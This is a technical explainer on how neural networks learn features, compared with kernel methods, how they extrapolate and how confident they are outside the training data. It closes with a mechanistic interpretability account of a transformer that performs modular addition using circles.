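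Once the weight on x₁ has grown, σ′ depends on x₁. The average for x₂ now contains a multiple of the average of label × x₁x₂, which is 1, so the weight on x₂ starts to grow too. When both weights are sizeable, σ′ generally has a component that depends on the product x₁x₂, so the weight on x₃ starts to grow in the same way.

If the label is just the last term, x₁x₂x₃, this process can't start:

| Inputs the unit already uses | New input that gets a signal, full staircase | New input that gets a signal, last term alone |
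|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | None |
| x₁ | x₂ | None |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₃ | x₃ |

Random starting weights provide a little signal, but it shrinks quickly as the product gets longer. For x₁x₂x₃, the signal for x₁ is roughly proportional to w₂w₃, which is about 1/30 with 30 inputs and starting weights of about 1/√30. For a product of seven inputs, the signal scales with the product of six starting weights and is about 1/27,000. An average over m examples has random error of about 1/√m, so detecting a signal that small would take several hundred million examples.

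Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers a special class of networks trained one layer at a time, with weights adjusted individually. In their experiments, a standard type of image network trained by ordinary gradient descent also learned these functions.

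A kernel method gets no such help from the lower terms, because its features stay the same after it has found x₁. With m examples, its prediction is a weighted sum of m functions that were fixed before it used any labels. There are 4,060 ways to choose three inputs out of 30, and the 4,060 products are uncorrelated. Averaged over all of them, a sum of m fixed functions can capture at most m/4,060 of the variation in the labels, which is under a quarter with 1,000 examples. For products of seven inputs, there are 2,035,800 choices, so 1,000 examples can capture at most 0.05% on average.

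Göring and colleagues tested a more complicated staircase with 30 inputs and eight terms, the longest of which multiplies seven inputs. After about 1,000 training examples, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below that of its tangent kernel. In a later theorem that they cite, the number of examples these networks need grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. However, the theorem's constant is doubly exponential in the length of the longest term, and the theorem assumes a similarly large hidden layer, so it suggests good scaling only for short terms.

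### The average gradient outer product

Staircase functions illustrate why learned features can help, but whoever designs one knows in advance which inputs matter. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a formula to predict which features a fully connected network learns on any task. The formula uses the slopes of the network's prediction with respect to its inputs, whereas the tangent kernel uses the slopes with respect to its weights.

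For each example, the gradient lists the slope of the prediction with respect to each input. These slopes form a square table in which the entry in row i and column j is slope i times slope j. The average of these tables over the data is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the prediction responds to each input, and its other entries show which inputs tend to influence the prediction together.

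For example, suppose that f(x) = x₁², where x₁ has a standard normal distribution (mean zero and variance one) and a second input, x₂, is irrelevant. The gradient is (2x₁, 0), so the table for one example is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 4x₁² | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 |

For f(x) = x₁², where the average of x₁² is 1, the average gradient outer product has a single non-zero entry, 4, in the top left corner. This correctly shows that x₁ is the only input that matters. Correlating f with x₁ would not show this, because the average of their product, x₁³, is zero. The average slope is also zero, because the positive and negative slopes cancel, but squaring the slopes prevents this.

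Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training makes each layer's weights match this table. Under this proposal, called the neural feature ansatz, if W is the matrix of weights into a layer, then WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product of the trained network with respect to that layer's input. An ansatz is a proposed form for an answer, not a proven result. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the total squared weight on one input, so in the example the first layer should put weight on x₁ and none on x₂.

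They tested the proposal by training networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a necktie or a smile, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. These are strong results, but in the tabular experiments they started the first-layer weights near zero to limit how much the starting values affected the comparison. Their proofs cover narrower cases, including a single training example, a single gradient step, and linear networks. The most general proof covers deep networks trained layer by layer, but it assumes normally distributed inputs and averages over random weights in infinitely wide later layers.

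Later work suggests that the ansatz is an approximation. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) found correlations that were high but below 1, and that varied with the architecture and the details of training. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the loss-minimising weights are almost uncorrelated with the average gradient outer product. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), between 83% and 90% of the average gradient outer product lay in the task-relevant directions, compared with 29% to 50% of the squared weight. The two shares would be equal if the matrices were proportional. That test didn't cover versions of the ansatz that use a power of the matrix, such as its square root, so those might still fit.

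Even if the ansatz held exactly, it would describe which inputs influence the prediction, whether or not they should. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the matrix to find that a network trained to detect lipstick was relying on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes in the same way reduced it by 27.22 points.

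### Feature learning without a neural network

We can compute the average gradient outer product for any differentiable function, including one fitted by a kernel method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this matrix to make kernel methods learn features. Their procedure, the recursive feature machine, fits a kernel method to the training data, computes the matrix from the fitted function, and uses it to change how the kernel measures distances between inputs. It then repeats these steps with the new distance. If the fitted function were x₁², the new distance would ignore x₂, so the kernel would treat two examples that differed only in x₂ as identical.

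On the 121 tabular datasets, the procedure averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without the feature-learning step and 79.37% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes, while the networks took five hours.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, then applied the procedure to the remainder problems described earlier, known as modular arithmetic. They divided by 61 and trained on a random subset of the possible sums. They represented each number as a list of 61 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. This format does not indicate that 5 is next to 6, or that the numbers wrap around from 60 to 0.

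Neural networks trained on modular arithmetic often exhibit grokking, in which accuracy on new sums jumps long after the network has fitted every training example. The kernel machines also showed this delay. They fitted the training data perfectly at every iteration, but their accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for about the first eight iterations, then rose sharply to 100%. The feature matrix changed gradually throughout, towards a pattern of stripes in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above. This pattern captures the wrap-around structure of modular arithmetic. An ordinary kernel method learned modular arithmetic easily, without any iteration, when its inputs were transformed by random matrices with such stripes.

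This result separates fitting the data from changing the features, which happen together in a network. The training error was zero throughout, so a better fit to the training data couldn't account for the improvement. Mallinar and colleagues also found striped features in neural networks trained on the task. They argue that both kinds of learner arrive at a similar algorithm, which other researchers had already found by reverse-engineering such networks.

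So feature learning is not unique to neural networks or gradient descent. But the result doesn't show that kernel machines can match everything networks do. The procedure learns one matrix that reweights and mixes the original inputs, and this matrix corresponds to the features in a network's first layer. The procedure doesn't build features out of other features over several layers, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open when those deeper features help.

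### The amount of change and the benefit

If learned features can help so much, one might expect a network whose features change more to do better on new examples. Göring and colleagues tested this by separating how much the features change from how much the change helps. They measured the benefit with the feature-learning gap:

gap(m) = error of the tangent kernel after m examples − error of the network after m examples.

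The kernel comes from the network itself, and both learners receive the same examples. A positive gap means the network did better than it would have with its starting features, and a perfectly lazy network has a gap of zero. The errors are measured on new examples from the training distribution. Much of the theory has the same restriction, and *Lecture notes* explicitly excludes distribution shifts.

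They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on the eight-term staircase, once with true labels and once with shuffled labels. Features learned from shuffled labels can't bring any real benefit, so if the amount of feature change indicated the benefit, that amount should differ clearly between the two cases.

One way to measure how much training changes a network's features is to compare its tangent kernel before and after training. On CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On the staircase, the kernel changed more with true labels from about 3,000 examples onward, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference without a corresponding change in the error on new examples.

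The network must still have changed its features, because a truly lazy network would have had the kernel's much higher error. The useful change was probably small relative to the whole kernel, so it barely showed up in a measure of total change.

Another measure is how few features in the last hidden layer are enough to reproduce the network's output. Strong feature learning concentrates the output in a few of them. The networks did this in much the same way with both sets of labels, which makes sense because a network can also organise its last layer around meaningless labels. In an appendix, Göring and colleagues measured how well the same features reproduce the true target function. On the staircase, this measure closely tracked the error on new examples. The result suggests that alignment with the target matters more than the amount of change, although the measure can't be used to predict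 how well a network will do on a real task because it requires knowing the target function.

They also adapted a measure from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, which estimates how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. With 20,000 examples, the first layer showed the expected pattern for true labels, with a few prominent features and the rest near zero. In the last layer, the network trained on shuffled labels (test loss 6.4) had the pattern normally associated with feature learning, while the network trained on true labels (test loss 0.0000002) had a diffuse pattern.

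The experiments covered only two tasks and three families of measures, and another measure does depend on the labels. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analysed a network with one hidden layer and calculated the distance between its average representations of aeroplanes and cars. As they varied the amount of noise in training, the distance peaked when the labels were true, but the peak nearly disappeared when the labels were random.

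However, in the limit that Corti and colleagues study, where the width and the number of examples grow in proportion, the average prediction still matches that of a fixed kernel method, apart from one rescaled constant. The labels affect the features, but this hardly improves the predictions. The result supports Göring and colleagues' main point, even though it also shows that some measures can distinguish real labels from random ones.

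More feature learning can be worse. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) reports that intermediate strengths of feature learning tend to give the lowest error in practice, and that choosing the right strength matters more as the data becomes more complex. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that regimes between lazy and rich can be best, depending on the task.

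### Which features come first

Researchers have recently proposed several theories to predict the order in which a network learns features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first, all the hidden units are dormant, meaning they barely affect the output. Each one gradually turns towards a direction in which its output correlates with the residual, which is the label minus the current prediction. The stronger this correlation, the faster the unit grows. Eventually one unit becomes large enough to affect the prediction, and the loss drops sharply. The active units then settle, the residual changes, and the remaining dormant units start to align with the new residual.

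Suppose the label is 3x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1. The network predicts u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, so each input has its own pair of weights. If the weights start very small, the pair for x₁ grows three times as fast as the pair for x₂, so if the network learns x₁ at time T, it learns x₂ at about 3T. The loss, defined as half the mean squared error, falls from 5 to 0.5 when the network learns x₁ and to zero when it learns x₂. A kernel method trained by gradient descent on the same two inputs would, at any moment, have covered the same fraction of the distance to each correct weight.

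Because learning depends on the residual, learning one feature can also keep the network from learning another. In the four-example dataset from the start, cue 1 matches every label and cue 2 matches three of them. With squared error and very small starting weights, this theory predicts that the network learns cue 1 but not cue 2, because cue 1 leaves no error for cue 2 to correct. The network would then be unable to use cue 2 on inputs where cue 1 is missing.

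Kunin and colleagues show that their theory recovers earlier results for linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. For modular addition, it predicts that networks learn waves of different frequencies in order of their strength in the target. The theory assumes one hidden layer, tiny starting weights, squared error and infinitely small gradient steps. Kunin and colleagues' proof that it matches gradient descent as the starting weights approach zero covers only networks like the one with paired weights above, and the general case remains unproven.

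*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies how much data a network with one hidden layer, trained with added random noise, needs before it starts to learn a feature. The hidden units stay close to their random starting distribution below a critical number of examples and abruptly align with the target above it. The paper's simplest theory, which treats each unit as responding only to the average of the others, roughly predicted this threshold but greatly underestimated the improvement that followed.

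The theory had left out a feedback effect. Units that happen to start better aligned with the target get larger updates, which reduces the error left for the other units to correct. A few units then specialise in the relevant inputs while most remain near their starting weights. A revised theory that adjusts the importance of each input separately matched the networks' error closely.

For deeper networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proposes that each layer selects features that are simple combinations of the previous layer's activations and have a strong low-degree correlation with the label. A low-degree correlation involves the feature itself or its square, not a more complicated function of it. In the earlier example, if the label is x₁² − 1, so that its average is zero, its average product is 0 with x₁, 2 with x₁², and 0 with x₂², so the first layer would select x₁.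 If the label were x₁x₂x₃, the first layer would select no feature, because neither a weighted sum of the inputs nor the square of such a sum correlates with that product.

Depth helps because each layer passes the selected features through a nonlinear function, and the next layer searches among the results. A pattern that is complicated in terms of pixels may then be simple in terms of features the network has already found. A new feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label rises above the random noise in the sample, so more data lets the network learn features that are more weakly correlated with the label.

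The derivation assumes that the layers train one at a time, from vanishingly small starting weights whose scales differ greatly between layers, and it covers only the early part of training. The paper presents the derivation's relevance to ordinary training as a hypothesis. In a test on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the procedure outperformed layer-by-layer gradient descent when data and training time were limited. This suggests that the selected features are useful, although the task is fairly easy.

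These theories mostly concern which features a network learns, whereas *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* calculates when learned features outperform fixed ones. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks without nonlinear functions, trained for only one gradient step. That step adds a component aligned with the labels to every layer's kernel. The component is five times as strong in the second hidden layer as in the first, and fourteen times as strong in the third.

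The paper then uses each layer's features in a kernel method that deliberately shrinks its weights to limit overfitting. The new component in effect multiplies all the predictions by a constant, which undoes some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. The learned features never beat the best fixed-feature version if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if they vary more in one direction that is unrelated to the label. Learning features helps when the inputs vary strongly in a direction that is informative enough about the label. For instance, if there are a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and the variation is extremely strong, the paper's guarantee of an advantage applies only when the signal-to-noise ratio along that direction exceeds about 0.06.

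A linear network can benefit only from structure in the inputs, because it computes weighted sums of them and cannot learn products. A nonlinear network can also use structure in the rule that connects the inputs to the label, such as the fact that x₁ leads to x₁x₂. This is why the networks in the staircase results beat their kernels by orders of magnitude, even though the staircase inputs also vary equally in every direction.

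## Mathematical results on inputs outside the training data

The comparisons between networks and kernel methods all measured error on new examples from the training distribution. Mathematics alone gives much weaker guarantees for inputs outside that distribution, because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they differ greatly on other inputs.

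### What the training data leaves open

Suppose a network has to learn y = x² from five examples, at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A ReLU network, whose hidden units use the function that replaces negative sums with zero (written relu), can fit all five examples with four units:

f(x) = 0.5 relu(x) + 0.5 relu(−x) + relu(x − 0.5) + relu(−x − 0.5)

This function is straight between neighbouring examples and bends only at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its slope is 1.5 between 0.5 and 1, and it keeps that slope for all inputs above 1 because it has no more bends.

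| x | True value, x² | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 |

A fifth hidden unit, relu(x − 2), would be off for all five examples. If its output weight is 5, the network returns the correct value of 9 at x = 3, and if the weight is −4, it returns 0, but the training loss is zero either way. Gradient descent leaves the unit's weights at their random starting values, because the slope of the loss is zero for every weight attached to a unit that is always off. Weight decay would shrink the output weight to zero and bring back the straight line. A single unit that squares its input could have given the right answer everywhere. The five examples are the same in all these cases, so the architecture and the training method determine the output at x = 3.

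Larger networks have the same freedom, which researchers call underspecification. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), networks that all scored at least 99% on the training distribution behaved differently from one another when the input pulses became weaker, stronger or rarer.

### Linear extrapolation

Every ReLU network with finitely many units eventually becomes straight along any line leading away from the data, because it eventually runs out of bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how soon this happens. Let v be a direction from the origin and t the distance travelled along it. They proved that, as t grows,

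f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h for any h > 0,

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. Bringing the network's slope within ε of β takes a distance of order 1/ε, so halving the discrepancy takes about twice the distance.

The proof assumes one hidden layer, squared error and the infinitely wide, lazy limit. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks, varying the depth, width and learning rate. Almost as soon as inputs left the training range, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in these networks' predictions.

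A ReLU network can therefore be accurate far from the data only if the true function is nearly linear along every line out from the origin. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at zero but is linear along each line out from the origin.

Even when the target is linear, a network can fail outside its training data. For example, relu(x) fits y = x perfectly on positive numbers but returns 0 for every negative one. Under the same assumptions as before, Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when they held one training input constant or restricted some to one sign.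 They suggest that misleading correlations do similar harm. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, some directions are missing because there are no camels on grass.

Designers can sometimes build the necessary nonlinearity into the network. Each step of a program that finds the shortest route on a map adds the length of a road to a known distance, which is linear, and then takes the smallest of the results, which is nonlinear. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition. Networks designed this way predicted well on larger graphs than those in training, but the designer has to know something about the solution in advance. Choosing a more suitable activation function is not always enough. Networks with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but deeper ones did not, because stacked squaring units produce higher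 powers.

### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The largest probability is the network's confidence. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the larger score minus the smaller.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, combined this with linear extrapolation. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, every class's score eventually changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two scores grows without limit unless their rates are equal. If the gap is α/2, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. They proved that the confidence tends to 100% for almost every starting input.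 The network's confidence therefore depends on the input's distance from the origin as well as its direction, although only the direction is evidence for the class.

Their theorem covers networks of any depth and doesn't assume lazy training. It requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the regions where the network is linear, which is very likely in a trained network. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, which is more restrictive. The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values are bounded. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies it to networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a future date, which can be arbitrarily far away.

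Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, still lets the confidence approach 100%, but further from the data. Training several networks and looking for disagreement doesn't necessarily help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, common measures of uncertainty for groups of ReLU networks also settle at a fixed value far from the data, so they stop changing as the input becomes less familiar.

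Changing the architecture helps. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Changing the training also helps. Hein and colleagues filled half of each batch with noise images, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. In effect, this added training data in regions the original data did not cover. The network became much less confident on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, with similar accuracy on the original task.

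### Classifiers that detect artificial life

A network can be highly confident on the wrong inputs even when inputs can't grow without limit. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, studied this because astrobiologists have proposed using machine learning to look for life in samples from other planets, which may be quite unlike anything on Earth. Nobody has alien life to test a classifier on, so they used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves. Earlier researchers had checked all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, and found 36,171 that could sustain a growing population, so the correct label is known for every possible input.

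Gupta and Adami trained a network on 57,872 programs, half of them replicators and half random non-replicators. On a separate test set with the same balance, it misclassified two of 7,236 programs, an accuracy of 99.97%. They then searched for programs that the network would label as replicators, changing one instruction at a time and keeping each change that raised the network's confidence. All 1,560 searches reached 100% confidence within 150 queries, but none of the resulting programs could replicate. Most differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of their nine instructions. The network seems to have learned what replicators typically look like, but not which exact combinations of instructions make one work.

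Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this result, because a string of nine letters can't be scaled up and the main network used a smooth relative of relu. A better explanation is that random programs rarely resemble replicators, so the training and test sets both contained few near misses. The network wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 non-replicators in the test set. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 3 billion of all possible programs, or roughly 80,000 for each real replicator. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but there are still plenty of false positives for a search to find.

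The search mattered a great deal. When Gupta and Adami accepted every change regardless of confidence, the best confidence in each run averaged only 19% to 29%. So the experiment is mainly evidence about what happens when someone optimises an input against a classifier, and a rock sample from Mars is not optimised this way. Gupta and Adami acknowledge that proposed life detectors use chemical measurements, not sequences, and that their study can only suggest a weakness in those detectors.

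They also conclude that all machine learning methods share the vulnerability, but the methods they tested differed considerably in how vulnerable they were. Logistic regression and a small transformer were fooled as completely as the main network. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an average confidence of 41% or 75%, depending on how the searches started. In 13% or 26% of runs, its best program was a real replicator.

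### Fallback to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to approach a constant rather than become more confident. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, such as 10% for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

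They tested image and text networks on eight datasets, with shifts such as photographs to sketches or one group of product reviewers to another. To measure how unfamiliar each new dataset was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the original network's predictions usually were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. The weights there act mostly on the few directions in which the training inputs produce strong activations. Activations from unfamiliar inputs tend to lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the biases, which don't depend on the input and happened to add up to roughly the best constant. The supporting theorem covers ReLU networks trained with infinitely small steps on inputs of limited size. It shows that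 the signal can easily collapse, but not that it does so for every unfamiliar input.

In practice, some inputs don't move predictions towards the constant. Adversarial examples produced larger activations than ordinary images and moved the predictions away from it. Networks that estimated people's ages fell back towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but random specks made them predict older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the signal stayed strong because the specks strongly activated a learned feature.

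The results of Hein and Kang are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two equally common classes have training inputs near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the network's score difference is 3x₁.

| Input | Score difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), typical of training | 3 | 95% |
| (0.1, 1), similar size but a different pattern | 0.3 | 57% |
| (10, 100), the same new pattern, 100 times larger | 30 | Almost 100% |

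Changing the pattern removes most of the signal, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and scaling up the new pattern amplifies the little that remains, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. If the network first rescaled every input to length one, the last two rows would both give 57%. Many modern networks contain a similar step, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in the infinitely wide lazy limit, one such step keeps the outputs bounded however far the input is from the training data.

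| Finding | Where it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation (Xu and colleagues) | ReLU networks, further out along a line from the origin; rate proved for one wide, lazy hidden layer | Output approaches a straight line |
| Growing confidence (Hein and colleagues) | ReLU classifiers whose inputs can grow without limit | Confidence approaches 100% |
| Fallback to a constant (Kang and colleagues) | Many-dimensional inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar patterns; a tendency with known exceptions | Output approaches the best constant |

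Some architectures make the fallback to a near-constant prediction more certain. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses networks that fill in a missing column of a table by comparing each new row with completed ones. If a new row is so unfamiliar that the network weights all the completed rows almost equally, the network makes nearly the same prediction as for any other such row.

Falling back to a constant can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing any class without seeing the picture earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is best. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became noisier, while ordinary classifiers never did. But if the network has no cautious option, the constant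 is still a wrong answer for most inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a constant may even be more dangerous than an extreme output, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value.

### A bound on error under shift

These results describe a network's outputs, but not how many of them will be wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on the error. Let S be the source of the training data, T the new source, and H the set of classifiers that the learner could choose from. For two classes, with high probability, every classifier h in H satisfies

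error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + sampling term + λ.

**Error on S** is the ordinary error on the training distribution, which a held-out test set can estimate.

**The divergence, ½d,** compares the inputs from the two sources. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. Researchers can in principle estimate it from unlabelled inputs, although finding the pair with the largest gap exactly usually takes too much computation.

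**The sampling term** accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a limited number of inputs. With m inputs from each source, it is 4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible H is, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails.

**The joint error, λ,** is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both.

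Measuring λ requires labels from the new source. Suppose the inputs from T are exactly like those from S, but every label is reversed. The divergence is zero, yet a classifier with no errors on S is wrong every time on T. Every classifier's two errors add up to 1, so λ = 1, but no one could tell this from the unlabelled inputs. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) notes that most methods for making the two sources' features look alike ignore λ for this reason. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how the two sources are related, which is also the starting point of *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010).

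The two invented cues from earlier show another limitation. Suppose H contains just two classifiers, one that follows cue A and one that follows cue B. Cue A is right 90% of the time on both S and T, while cue B is right 95% of the time on S and 50% on T. If their errors are independent, the classifiers disagree on 14% of inputs from S and 50% from T, so ½d is 0.36. Cue A has the lower total error, 0.1 + 0.1, so λ is 0.2. With unlimited data, the sampling term vanishes.

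| Classifier | Error on S | ½d | λ | Bound on T | Actual error on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Cue B | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Both bounds hold, but the bound is lower for the worse classifier. For classifiers in the same set, the bounds differ only in the error on the training distribution S, so the bound is always lowest for the classifier that does best on S. It can't be used to tell which feature will still be predictive after the shift.

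For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to give any information. A set of classifiers flexible enough to fit any labelling of m inputs has D of at least m. With 50,000 inputs, the sampling term is then above 19, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that ordinary networks can be about this flexible. Because the bound cannot predict how much accuracy a network loses on real new data, that loss has to be measured.

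### The convex hull and the meaning of "outside"

In the x² example, the training examples ran from −1 to 1, so it was obvious which inputs were outside the data. With more than one input variable, the usual generalisation of that interval is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For three points on a page, it is the triangle between them. People often call predictions inside the hull interpolation and those outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be harder.

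Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is of little use for data with many dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions with d large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the examples unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples, and even the small photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 dimensions.

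Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which aren't spread evenly through a ball. They passed ImageNet pictures through a trained network and kept a few randomly chosen activations from the 512 in its representation. With 10 activations, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. That fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. Whether new data falls inside the hull depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the data. This number can be large even if the data varies in only a few ways, because a single curve can bend through many dimensions.

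Nearly all the test images that networks classify correctly are therefore outside the hull. The inputs to the staircase functions, lists of +1s and −1s, are corners of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. Every input that the network hadn't seen was thus outside the hull, yet the network's error on them was tiny. Almost every prediction on data like this requires extrapolation, so the need to extrapolate is no reason to expect an error. A new picture from the same collection and a picture of a husky on a beach are both almost certainly outside the hull, so hull membership can't distinguish them.

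Distance from the training examples seems to be more informative than whether an image is inside their hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) examined test images in a network's 16-dimensional representation. Images close to the training examples were likely to be classified correctly even outside the hull, and images far from them were more likely to be misclassified even inside it. But these distances depend on the network's representation. If two kinds of animal differ only in a property that the network ignores, they will be close together in the representation, however large that difference is.

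*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes inputs outside the convex hull of the training data but still in the smallest flat space containing it from inputs outside that space, and calls the second case hyperpolation. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is then always zero, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. The model can be highly accurate for every value of x₁ when x₂ is zero, but when x₂ is nonzero, the prediction also depends on w₂, which the data never influenced.

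## What is found inside trained networks

A network's training data doesn't determine how it behaves on other inputs, but researchers can examine what the network computes. The clearest example is a small network that learned a form of addition.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. A transformer converts each item in a sequence into a list of numbers, moves information between positions with a mechanism called attention, and then passes the result through ordinary hidden units. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Like the kernel machines that learn modular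 arithmetic, the network showed grokking. It soon fitted every training pair, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

The method the network learned is easiest to see with remainders after division by 5. The numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and adding 4 means moving four steps around it. Five steps make a full turn, so the final position gives the remainder. For 3 + 4, moving four steps from 3 ends at 2. For this sum, a network using this method gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is largest at c = 2.

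| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network never receives the 7, so it has to work from the positions of 3 and 4. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. Writing A and B for the two angles, school trigonometry gives the position of the sum:

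cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

This is the position of 2. If C is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. Since cos C and sin C are fixed for each candidate, they can serve as the weights of the final layer.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring points are so close that the best wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network widened this gap by using five circles. The next number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further round, depending on the circle, and Nanda and colleagues call these step sizes the key frequencies. If the scores from the five circles are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5, the next number along gets about −2.0, and the best wrong answer gets about 2.6.

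The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. The final weights draw almost entirely on ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When the researchers deleted those directions from the hidden activations, the loss on test pairs rose from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. Deleting everything except those directions halved the original loss.

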